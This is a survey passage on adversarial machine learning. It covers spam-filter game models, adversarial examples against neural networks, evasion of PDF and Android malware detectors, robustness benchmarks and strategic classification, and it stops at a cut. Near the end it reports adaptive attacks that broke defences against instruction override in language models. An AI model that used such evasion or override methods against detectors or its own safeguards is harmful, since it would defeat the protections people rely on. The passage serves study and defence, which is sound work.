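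Lowd and Meek's attacker, whose penalty rose by a fixed amount per unit of change, put the whole change into one feature. Squaring penalizes large changes disproportionately, so this sender spreads the change over every word the filter uses. Adding 1.5 units of "thesis" cancels the whole score of 3.0 at a squared distance of 2.25, while spreading the change in proportion to the weights cancels it at a squared distance of 0.73.

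With a linear loss, every message's score falls by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖² / ρ_S. If the learner uses the hinge loss, a spam message has zero loss only if its score is still at least 1 after the fall, and a legitimate message only if its score has fallen to −1 or below. In terms of the original messages:

spam: score ≥ 1 + κ

legitimate mail: score ≤ −(1 − κ)

This is an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins. The learner sets a wider margin on the spam side because spam will move towards the threshold, and a narrower one on the other side because legitimate mail will move away from it. As messages become harder to change, κ shrinks to zero and the method reduces to the ordinary support vector machine.

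In the linear case, the game's effect on the word weights depends on Brückner and Scheffer's filter having no separate constant. If it had one, and training didn't penalise it, the learner could cancel the fall in every score by raising the constant by κ. The game would then change only the threshold, and the word weights would be those of the ordinary support vector machine.

A logistic loss avoids this because S′ depends on the score. S′ is close to 1 for a message that the filter is sure to flag and close to 0 for one that passes easily. With the same filter and ρ_S = 10, the score of the "free offer" message falls by about 1.1, but the score of a message containing only "meeting" and "thesis" falls by just 0.03, because its sender has almost nothing to gain from lowering it.

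Brückner and Scheffer checked whether this happened with real messages. At ρ_S = 4, the setting they reported that penalized changes least, the sender added or deleted about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one. At ρ_S = 64, spam changed by about 16 words and legitimate mail by almost none. Unlike Dalvi and colleagues' model, theirs did not assume that honest people leave their messages alone. Legitimate messages stayed nearly the same because they were already getting through.

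These word counts are sums of fractions. The derivation lets features take any value, whereas a real message either contains "thesis" or doesn't. Brückner and Scheffer used numerical combinations of words, which vary more smoothly, but a finite set of word lists can't fill a continuous space, so some of the sender's calculated responses don't match any message a person could write.

### Does the order of moves matter in practice?

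The 2011 tests used the same four collections, with samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000. The table shows how often, out of 80 comparisons, the method in each row did significantly better and significantly worse than the method in each column. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference.

| | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Nash logistic regression |
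|---|---|---|---|
| Learner first, logistic sender loss | 69 won, 6 lost | 57 won, 5 lost | 16 won, 14 lost |
| Learner first, linear sender loss | 54 won, 6 lost | 48 won, 6 lost | 17 won, 33 lost |
| Nash logistic regression | 72 won, 0 lost | 72 won, 0 lost | – |

Filters did clearly better on later mail when they allowed for a sender who wants mail delivered. The order of moves made little difference, and it mattered less than the choice between a linear and a logistic loss for the sender. The logistic filter in which the learner moves first and the Nash filter did not differ significantly in 50 of their 80 comparisons, and the Nash filter had the better record against both ordinary methods.

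The test wasn't a good way to compare the two orders, though, because the spammers weren't responding to any of these filters. The filters may have done well mainly because they coped better with general change in spam. The results for TREC 2007 are consistent with this. Most of the methods performed about equally well on that collection, which covers only April to July 2007, and Brückner and Scheffer believe the old and new messages were too alike for modelling a game to help.

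The advantage also shrank as the training sample grew from 50 messages to 3,200. Large providers have far more mail than that (Lowd and Meek used 500,000 Hotmail messages), so the tests are better evidence about filters trained on little data than about those that protect most inboxes.

### When the attacker moves first

In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, the attacker moves first, choosing how to alter bad inputs. The learner then sees the altered inputs and builds the best classifier for them. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton wanted to predict where this contest would end, so that a learner could choose features that would still work at that point.

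The attacker earns a fixed profit of 1 for each bad input that passes, minus an amount a for every unit of change. The learner's best reply to any planned change is easy to calculate, because in this model the learner knows the distributions of both good and bad inputs. Finding the attacker's most profitable plan is harder. Kantarcioglu and colleagues estimate each plan's profit by drawing random inputs, altering them and averaging the results. They search for better plans with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

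They tried this on artificial data with six features. The figures below are the attacker's average profit per bad input.

| Cost of rejecting a good input, relative to passing a bad one | No changes made | Changes free (a = 0) | a = 0.2 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.495 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.310 | 0.843 | 0.316 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.610 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.623 |

When altering inputs carried no penalty, the attacker made bad inputs resemble good ones and profits rose sharply. Even a small penalty removed nearly all of the gain, and the search found nothing much better than leaving the inputs unchanged. Kantarcioglu and colleagues conclude that a learner should prefer features that are hard to alter. They credit the reduced share of spam in 2005 to checking senders' network addresses and blocking mail sent directly from home computers, while filters that relied on easily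 changed words remained in dispute.

They also state that once the two sides reach this equilibrium, neither will change its behaviour if they play again. That is true if the attacker moves first in every round and the learner retrains immediately. But the attacker's plan is best only if a new filter will follow. If the learner leaves the filter in place for a month, the attacker may well do better by adjusting to it.

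Brückner and Scheffer object that this order is backwards, because an attacker who reveals the new spam before the learner trains leaves the learner with an ordinary training problem. The objection is strong for a filter that stays in use for months, but weaker for one that retrains within minutes of a new spam campaign.

### What each side has to know

| Who moves first | What the game assumes | When it goes wrong |
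|---|---|---|
| Neither | Each side knows both cost functions, can't see the other's choice and plays the only equilibrium. | The sender tests the filter, misjudges the learner's costs or simply doesn't play the equilibrium. |
| Learner | The sender knows the filter and chooses the cheapest response. | The sender knows much less, or has costs that the learner didn't expect. |
| Attacker | The learner sees the altered inputs before choosing a classifier. | Attackers change their inputs again once the classifier is in use. |

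The sender has the hardest task when both sides move simultaneously. A spammer would have to know how the provider weighs lost mail against missed spam, calculate the equilibrium and stick to it. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the sender does something else, both sides may do arbitrarily badly. If the learner moves first, the sender only has to look at the filter and choose its best response, which is closer to what a spammer with a test account can do.

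Moving first also guarantees the learner a loss no higher than in the simultaneous game, if the sender has a single best response to every filter. The learner could always commit to the equilibrium filter from the simultaneous game, and the sender would then respond with the equilibrium changes. The guarantee holds only if the learner models the sender's losses correctly and finds the best filter overall, not just a locally best one.

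Brückner and colleagues point out that it is usually pessimistic to assume the attacker knows the filter fully, since neither email providers nor credit card companies publish their defences. Lowd and Meek's results show how a patient attacker can overcome much of that secrecy. Brückner and colleagues suggest that when a learner keeps adding new spam to the training data, the two sides are playing the simultaneous game repeatedly. Lenders and colleges that announce their criteria are a clearer case of the learner moving first, as it does in Hardt and colleagues' model of applicants.

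*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats games in which the learner moves first as a case of performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they predict. Here the filter's weights are the model, and the sender's best response determines the mail the filter receives.

### Exact solutions for squared losses

The 2011 method may stop at a filter that is only locally best. Researchers have since found exact solutions for a version in which the learner predicts a number and both sides use squared losses. The sender wants each prediction to come out at a target z, and pays γ times the squared distance for changing the input. The best response again runs along the weight vector, and it has a simple effect:

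new prediction = (old prediction + α × z) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖² / γ

The new prediction is a weighted average of the learner's original prediction and the sender's target. If α is 1, the prediction moves halfway to the target. Larger model weights give the sender more influence, because each unit of change to the input moves the prediction further.

Substituting this formula removes the inner problem but leaves an awkward fraction. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) turns the result into convex programs, which standard software can solve exactly. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) gives a simpler form, using a change of variables that turns every choice of weights into a point on a sphere of radius 1 and the learner's loss into an ordinary sum of squared errors. Although the sphere isn't convex, this is one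 of the few non-convex problems for which an algorithm can find the overall best answer.

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve the sphere problem by alternating between two easy steps. One solves linear equations without the sphere constraint, and the other moves the result back onto the sphere. The equations have the same matrix each time, so the program does the slowest part of the computation only once. On sparse artificial data with 30,000 features and 15,000 examples, the new method took 0.7 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for the faster of the convex programs and 1.3 seconds for the best earlier method on the sphere. With 90,000 examples, the earlier method was faster, taking 2.8 seconds compared with 9.0 for the new one. On data that weren't sparse, the new method was only about twice as fast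 as the convex program.

Slow computation was an obstacle to using these games, and the solvers have largely removed it for this version, though the method covers only linear predictors with squared losses. The solvers don't make the model of the sender more realistic. The tests on real data, which included wine ratings and insurance records, used invented targets for the sender.

### Several best responses

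The sender has one best response to each filter when changes to a message are penalized by squared distance, but often has several when the changes must be whole words. Suppose a spam message contains only "offer", which scores 1.0 in the example filter, and that adding any word carries the same penalty. Adding "thesis" lowers the score to −1.0, and adding "meeting" lowers it to −0.2. Either word gets the message through, so a spammer who cares only about delivery has no preference between them. The learner is better off if the spammer adds "meeting", because the hinge loss is then 1.2 instead of 2.0.

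Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop the requirement that the attacker have a single best response and let the learner prepare for the one that is worst for it. Their attacker chooses how often each word appears in newly generated spam, instead of editing particular messages. They prove that this attacker can have several best responses, but the proof is a weak reason to prepare for the worst one. It uses two different settings that generate exactly the same message, so the learner's loss is the same under both.

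They trained on the 2,000 oldest messages in a collection of mail and tested on later years. In every year from 2003 onwards, at least one version of their filter beat the 2011 model. This comparison favours their filter, because the versions differed in how much spam the attacker could generate, and a learner would have to choose one without seeing the later mail. The best results came from small amounts of generated spam, equal to 5% or 7.5% of the spam in the training data. Larger amounts skewed the filter towards spam that nobody sends. In a similar test on fake Amazon reviews, the 2011 model was better from 2004 to 2006, and every version of the new one was better from 2012 to 2014.

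An attacker with no limits on what it can generate may produce nonsense. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* illustrates this with a fake security warning. A reworded version kept its meaning and had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. A string of meaningless letters had a similarity of 0.735 but evaded the classifier better, so an unrestricted attacker would choose it. Requiring a minimum similarity made the results much less dependent on where the algorithm started. Of the minimums tried, the lowest, 0.9, gave the worst typical performance.

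The 2011 model did worse than both newer methods in these tests in most years, and on the Amazon reviews it struggled to beat ordinary logistic regression. The comparison somewhat favours the newer methods because it uses their best settings for each year. However, its measure of performance is better than the F-measure used in the 2011 tests, because it counts both spam correctly flagged and legitimate messages correctly passed. The F-measure ignores the number of legitimate messages correctly passed, so a filter that flags everything can score well when most mail is spam.

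### Yes-or-no features

Li and Vorobeychik treat each word as either present or absent. They write the learner's task as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the formulas are linear and only some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Their method was the first to find the best possible filter for yes-or-no features against two general classes of attacker.

The complete program is difficult to solve because it must allow for every message a spammer might send. Li and Vorobeychik use constraint generation, which starts with a few of the possible messages. The method finds the best filter for those, works out how attackers would respond to it, adds any responses that were missing and solves the problem again. It can stop when the attackers' best responses are all on the list, which usually happens long before the list includes every possible message.

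Integer programs still become slow as the number of words grows, so Li and Vorobeychik also propose a simpler method based on retraining. The learner trains a filter, computes how each spam message would evade it, adds the evasions to the training data as spam and trains again. In the example, the learner would add the message "free, offer, thesis, meeting" to the training data, and the new filter would give less weight to "thesis" and "meeting". In the next round, the learner would look for the easiest disguise against the new filter. The learner does all this before deploying the filter, unlike the retraining that happens only after spammers reveal a trick.

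The original spam stays in the training data throughout, so the learner is still penalised for missing undisguised spam, which Dalvi and colleagues' second filter let through. The rounds are not guaranteed to end. If they do, the data contain the attackers' best responses to the final filter as well as all their earlier responses, so the total training loss that the learner minimises is an upper bound on the loss those attackers can cause.

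In Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, the integer program did significantly better than several existing methods, and retraining came close to it while handling much larger problems. Their approach also still worked well when the real attacker differed from the one they assumed. Retraining needs only a way to train a classifier and a way to compute attacks on it, so it works with almost any kind of classifier, including those for which the attacker's best response can't be written as a formula.

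## From spam filters to adversarial examples in neural networks

A linear filter gives each word one fixed weight, so the best words to add are the same for every message. A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. For a while this seemed to protect against evasion. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) quote Šrndić and Laskov, whose strongest attack was suited to linear classifiers and got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Šrndić and Laskov guessed that the detector's calculation was too complicated for an attacker to work backwards through.

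### Following the slope of the score

An attacker doesn't have to work backwards if the score changes smoothly with the features. Calculus then gives the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises or falls as each feature changes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used it to evade support vector machines and neural networks. Their attacker changes the features slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats, without straying too far from the original:

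choose x′ to minimise score(x′), given that distance(x, x′) ≤ d_max

This attacker lowers the score as far as the limit on changes allows, because a small shift in the threshold would let the learner catch a version that only just passes. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer instead stopped at the passing version that was easiest to produce.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords evaded a linear support vector machine almost every time. An attacker who didn't know the detector's weights, and trained a substitute on 100 other files, did only slightly worse.

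Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, largely because of a weakness in the attack. The attack relied on the gradient of the network's score, which gives little guidance far from the decision boundary because the score hardly changes there. It worked considerably better once it was also designed to favour files that resembled known harmless ones.

### Images that look unchanged

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached a similar method while studying how networks represent images, with no attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a different, chosen label:

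minimise the length of r

subject to: the network gives x + r the chosen label, and every pixel stays within its normal range

This has the same form as Dalvi and colleagues' minimum cost camouflage, with distance in place of cost and a chosen label in place of "passed". The changes to the images were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues had expected visible changes to the objects or their backgrounds. They named the altered images adversarial examples and made one from every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

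On handwritten digits, they measured how large a change it took to make a classifier get every training image wrong.

| Classifier | Errors on unaltered test digits | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty on weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, very heavy penalty on weights | 20% | 0.14 |
| Neural network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Neural network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

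The networks made far fewer ordinary errors than the linear classifiers but were about as easy to mislead as the lightly penalised one. A very heavy penalty roughly doubled the change needed to mislead a linear classifier, but also caused many more ordinary errors.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes chosen to mislead a classifier. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable, about half of them were still classified correctly. Changes chosen to mislead one classifier also misled another. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to mislead the larger one, but made no errors on images altered by a greater amount of random noise.

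Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that linear classifiers share this weakness, which people often took for a flaw of deep networks. As with interval data, small changes to many features add up in a linear score. A digit image has 784 pixels. If their weights average 0.1 in size, moving each pixel by 0.05 can shift the score by 3.9, more than the total score of the "free offer" message.

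Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, evaded linear spam filters with a few changes a decade before Szegedy and colleagues' results became widely known in 2014. Many later papers nevertheless date the study of such attacks from 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. They also say that Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 defence is "not very different" from training networks on adversarial examples. That comparison is loose, because the defence recalculates probabilities for one predicted disguise. Li and Vorobeychik's retraining is a closer match. Biggio and Roli are still right in their main historical claim, since evasion, substitute classifiers and defences that anticipate an attack all came before the image results. But the spam research had not shown that a change too small for people to see could be enough to evade a classifier.

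### The adversarial training objective

Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit-recognition network. Its error rate on unaltered digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a weight penalty alone. These error rates don't measure resistance to attack.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made resistance itself the goal of training:

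choose θ to minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of
the largest value of L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ in S

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the learner's loss, y is the correct label and S is the set of allowed changes. In their experiments, S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a limit ε. They trace this kind of problem back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. Globerson and Roweis's deletion training is a special case of it.

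Globerson and Roweis could find the worst deletions by sorting, and their training problem was convex, but neither is true for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst change by starting at a random point within the limit and taking repeated gradient steps that raise the loss, moving back inside whenever a step goes too far. They then update the weights as if the altered image were an ordinary training example. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the change really is the worst one. The training loss fell steadily even though neither condition holds exactly.

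The method depends on finding changes to an image that raise the network's loss almost as much as possible. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images with very similar losses, so a gradient search is unlikely to find a much worse one, though an isolated one could still exist. Training with a single large gradient step takes less computation, but it failed when larger changes were allowed, because the network learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that the step produced. Small networks also failed, and some gave every image the same label.

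The table shows accuracy after adversarial training. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Test images | Digits, each pixel moved by up to 0.3 of its range | CIFAR-10, each pixel moved by up to 8 of 255 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Altered by an attacker who knows the network | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Altered to mislead a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

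Without adversarial training, an attack using a single gradient step cut accuracy on digits from 99.2% to 6.4%. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images more for the photograph network than for the digit network. With the same network design, the error rate on unaltered photographs was 4.8% after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training.

### What changed from the spam games

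The attacker in this objective differs from a spammer in what limits a change, what counts as success and how much the attacker knows.

| Model | What the attacker tries to do | What limits the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | gain the most from delivered spam, minus the cost of changes | the value of a delivered message |
| Brückner and Scheffer | get mail delivered without changing it much | a penalty that grows with squared distance |
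| Globerson and Roweis | raise the learner's loss | K deletions |
| Mądry and colleagues | raise the learner's loss | ε per pixel |

**Researchers replaced the cost of changing an input with a limit on how far it can be changed.** Altering a pixel has no obvious cost, and a limit needs only one number. Researchers can also raise the limit gradually and plot how accuracy falls, which is how Biggio and Roli recommend comparing classifiers. The limit leaves out the attacker's decision about whether an attack is worthwhile, which mattered a great deal in Kantarcioglu and colleagues' simulation. Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

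**In research on adversarial examples, the attacker's goal changed from causing a specific error to causing any error.** This makes the game zero-sum, so the attacker maximizes the same loss function that the learner minimizes. Researchers can run the test on any labelled dataset, including photographs of frogs and trucks that no one has a reason to disguise. But the learner also defends against errors that no one wants to cause, as it already did in deletion training. Each such defence uses some of the network's capacity and may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

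Some of the spam models already assumed that the attacker knew the filter, but Lowd and Meek's attacker had to query it. Work on neural networks shifted to an attacker who knows the whole network and can calculate the gradient directly. A defence that withstands this attacker doesn't depend on secrecy. But assuming complete knowledge leaves out the protection a learner can gain by making queries difficult or by retraining before an attacker finishes. In the CIFAR-10 results, accuracy was 18 percentage points higher against an attacker who had only a separately trained copy than against one who knew the network itself.

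### Files that still have to work

For an image, the features are the pixels, so an attacker who has calculated the new features has practically made the new image. This isn't true of spam or malicious software. A detector's list of features may record, for example, that a program asks for access to the camera. An attacker can easily change that entry from 1 to 0, but must still produce a program that matches the new list and does its job.

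Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four requirements for a real altered object:

- The attacker must have a way to make the change. Adding to a PDF is easier than removing from it.
- The object must keep its function. Malware still has to run, just as a spam message still has to sell.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
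- The change must survive routine processing, such as a program that strips out unused code.

Changing a real app also has side effects. An attacker who wants one feature typical of harmless apps has to add code that produces it, and that code may bring in a dozen other features, some of them typical of malware. The attacker therefore has to judge each addition by its total effect on the classifier's score.

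Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on about 170,000 Android apps, of which 17,625 were malicious. Their attack added components from real harmless apps to malicious ones, arranged so that the new code never ran. They targeted DREBIN, a linear detector with yes-or-no features, and a hardened version that caps the size of each weight so that an attacker has to change more features. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, DREBIN caught 5,330 before any attack and the hardened version caught 4,108. The researchers could produce an evasive version of every detected app except those on which their editing software crashed, taking a few minutes per app on average. Spreading weight evenly across features had helped spam filters against unexpected attackers, but here it only forced the attack to change more features, which was easy to do.

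Their attacker knew the detector completely, so a criminal without that knowledge would probably do worse. On the other hand, they trained and tested the detectors on apps from the same period, so the results don't include the accuracy that detectors usually lose on newer software.

Because real objects are so constrained, training against imaginary changes to features might prepare a detector for the wrong attacks. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how far this is true for malicious PDFs in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They used an automated attack called EvadeML, which edits real files and checks on an isolated computer that each one still behaves maliciously. They then hardened two versions of each detector with the kind of retraining that Li and Vorobeychik had proposed. They trained one version on files that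 EvadeML had produced and the other on lists of features altered by an imaginary attacker who, much like Brückner and Scheffer's sender, balances lowering the detector's score against a penalty for squared distance from the original features.

The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to find an evasive version.

| Detector | Original | Trained on altered features | Trained on real altered files |
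|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (file structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost (file structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate (content, numerical features) | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate (content, yes-or-no features) | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Training on imaginary changes fully prepared the content detectors but only partly prepared the structure detectors. Tong and colleagues improved the structure detectors by identifying conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. One example is the part of a file's structure that leads to its harmful script. Training on imaginary changes that left these features intact was effective for the structure detectors too. Ordinary statistical methods for selecting important features did not find the conserved ones, because a feature can be essential to an attack and still be common in harmless files.

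The last column of the table overstates the benefit of training on real files, since those detectors faced the same attack in training and testing. When Tong and colleagues tried several other attacks, the detectors trained on EvadeML's files were fragile. Those trained on altered features, with the conserved ones held fixed, resisted all of the attacks well. Training against an unrealistic attack can therefore work better than training against a realistic one, provided the simulated attack respects the few constraints that matter most. Training on altered features did reduce accuracy on ordinary files somewhat, mainly when the detector had to keep false alarms very rare.

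### Who would make an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on defending networks did not consider a plausible attacker. They counted more than fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep a change undetectable, and found no compelling case.

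Attackers usually have easier options. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a copyright detector, but the viewers want to watch and will put up with a cropped picture. Malware authors can rewrite a program however they like as long as it still works. The most common example in the literature is a stop sign with small alterations that mislead a self-driving car, but an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues exempted some earlier work on spam and malware because it had given realistic reasons for its limits.

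They also described an attack in which the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for a mistake. A defence that raises the error rate on unaltered images, as adversarial training did on CIFAR-10, makes this attack easier. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers of the expected kind accounted for at least 7.1% of cases.

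Mądry and colleagues' digit network was protected against few kinds of changes to an image. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also made the network misread the digit, after a median of six tries.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both this critique and the 2014 paper on linear classifiers, defended the small-change setting as basic research on a toy problem meant to be easy to evaluate. If a change is small enough, the correct label stays the same, so researchers can test a network on any number of new inputs without labeling them by hand. Goodfellow also argued that counting errors on ordinary images misses what matters for security, such as whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it on other networks.

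The reply justifies the test but not the security claims that many papers attached to it. If a network fails on tiny changes, it also fails against any attacker who can make both tiny and larger changes. Passing the test is weak evidence that a network would withstand such an attacker, as the altered backgrounds showed. Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow included, conceded that the best solutions to the toy problem had so far not carried over to other kinds of change. Tong and colleagues' PDF results are a partial exception, though they came from a model that penalized changes and included some knowledge of how the files work.

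### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that secure neural networks were "within reach", but progress since then has been slow. The usual measure is RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks in its CIFAR-10 ranking for changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, all published between 2018 and 2024.

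*Robust Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on one small network under AutoAttack. A method from 2020 correctly classified 81.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 50.1% of attacked ones, and a method from 2023 got 81.9% and 49.4%. Both did worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The 2020 method got 54.1% of unaltered images and 25.2% of attacked ones right, and the 2023 method got 52.1% and 24.3%. The best networks do better because they are much larger. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a very wide network with 94 layers as the CIFAR-10 leader, and Mądry and colleagues had already found that size helps.

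A fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because its designer knows the test in advance. A fairer evaluation adapts the attack to the defence, so that the learner again moves first. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises three such evaluations of image classifiers. Adaptive attacks evaded all ten detection methods in one study, seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference in another, and all thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 in the third. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that the standard tests still severely overestimate one newer family of defences.

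Adversarial training has held up under adaptive evaluation, but it gets harder to apply as models grow, protects poorly against kinds of change it wasn't trained on and still lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Some other defences come with a mathematical proof that no change within a certain distance of the input can alter the decision. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, that distance is typically smaller than a change a person could notice.

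Adaptive attacks have also broken defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve well-known defences meant to stop users or planted text from overriding a model's instructions, and all of them failed fully or substantially. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed or generic attacks, which the paper describes as worse than evaluation practice in image research ten years earlier.

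## Publishing a decision rule that applicants will game

Some college applicants who adjust to a decision rule deserve to be accepted, unlike spammers. Hardt and colleagues modeled decisions of this kind. In their model, the learner publishes its rule, because regulations sometimes require openness and because they wanted to know how accurate a rule can be without secrecy.

Their main example is based on studies showing that children from homes with many books do better at school. A college could use the number of books to predict an applicant's success, but the prediction would stop working once parents found out and filled their attics with unread books.

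### The Jury and the Contestant

Hardt and colleagues call the learner the Jury and the applicant the Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f, which gives every possible set of attributes +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). A Contestant with attributes x sees the rule and presents attributes y, at a cost c(x, y). The payoffs are:

applicant: f(y) − c(x, y)

learner: the probability that f(y) = h(x)

The correct decision, h(x), depends on the original attributes x, so buying books doesn't change whether a child is qualified. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so an applicant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. If the cost is exactly 2, the applicant in the model makes no change by assumption.

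The learner moves first, as in Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 game, but here its payoff depends on everyone who might apply, not only on the training examples.

Suppose children from homes with at least 50 books are qualified, and each book costs 0.02. A family will then buy up to 99 books to get a child accepted.

| Published cut-off | Homes that get in | Cost to a family with 60 books |
|---|---|---|
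| 50 books | all of them | 0 |
| 100 books | those that had at least 1 book | 0.80 |
| 120 books | those that had at least 21 | 1.20 |
| 150 books | those that had at least 51 | 1.80 |

The obvious cut-off of 50 screens no one out, because even a family with no books can get in for 1.00. A cut-off of 150 classifies every family correctly except the one with exactly 50 books. Families with fewer than 50 can't afford to reach it, and the family with exactly 50 would have to pay exactly 2, so it doesn't try. A cut-off of 149 classifies that family correctly too.

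Gaming is still worthwhile under the higher cut-off, but only for qualified families. A family with 60 books now has to buy 90 more to reach the cut-off.

### Why one cut-off is enough

Books are a simple case because there is only one attribute. Hardt and colleagues prove that a single cut-off is still the best rule with many attributes, as long as the cost function is separable:

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

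We can think of c₂(y) as the cost of presenting y, and c₁(x) as the credit an applicant gets for starting at x. In the book example, both are 0.02 times the number of books. The definition also requires everyone to have at least one option with zero cost.

The proof starts with any rule, however complicated, and shows that a cut-off does just as well:

1. The price of presenting y is the same for everyone, and only the credit differs. The cheapest set of attributes that the rule accepts is therefore the same for every applicant. Let its price be s.
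2. An applicant gets in if s − c₁(x) is less than 2, which means that c₁(x) is greater than s − 2.
3. Now replace the rule with one that accepts every y whose price is at least s. The cheapest way in still has price s, so exactly the same applicants get in.

For example, a college could accept only students with exactly 150 books at home. Families with more would throw some away, which costs nothing, so the college would admit the same students as if it had required at least 150.

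The learner therefore only has to choose s. Qualified homes have a credit of at least 1 and acceptance is worth 2, so the cut-off s should be 1 + 2 = 3, the price of 150 books.

The proof also shows that who gets in under a published rule depends only on c₁(x), so an attribute that applicants can change at no cost can't help, however well it predicts success. If costs are linear, with a fixed cost per unit of change in each attribute, the best rule weights attributes by those costs, and the data determine only the cut-off. The best achievable accuracy, which Hardt and colleagues call the strategic maximum, can therefore be far below what the same attributes would allow if nobody changed them.

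### Finding the cut-off from examples

In practice the learner doesn't know the correct decision for everyone. It has a cost function and a sample of applicants with their original attributes and correct labels. For each example, the algorithm gets a candidate cut-off by adding 2 to the example's credit, or uses the highest available price below that sum. It also considers rejecting everyone. It counts how many examples each candidate rule would get wrong after gaming and publishes the one with the fewest errors.

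Suppose the sample has homes with 20, 45, 55 and 90 books, and only the last two are qualified. The candidate cut-offs are 120, 145, 155 and 190 books. Leaving aside ties at a cost of exactly 2, a cut-off of 155 classifies all four homes correctly. It would wrongly reject a qualified family with 52 books, but a larger sample would reduce such errors.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the published rule's error rate is within ε of the lowest that any published rule could achieve. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially as ε shrinks, but the constants in the proof are large. To come within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the stated condition requires about 400,000 examples, though choosing a single number usually takes far fewer.

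The guarantee holds even if the correct decisions follow a pattern that no efficient program could learn, because the learner never has to learn it. A stronger version lets a school use the same sample for many purposes, such as predicting grades and later finding good basketball players. It requires that the set of possible targets be learnable from a reasonable number of examples, but not that the learning be fast.

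Applicants may also have several ways to change, each with its own separable cost, and choose the one with the lowest cost. The learner then sets a cut-off for each way and accepts only applicants who meet every cut-off. The running time grows as the number of examples raised to the power of the number of ways, so 1,000 examples and three ways give about a billion combinations of cut-offs.

### When costs don't fit one scale

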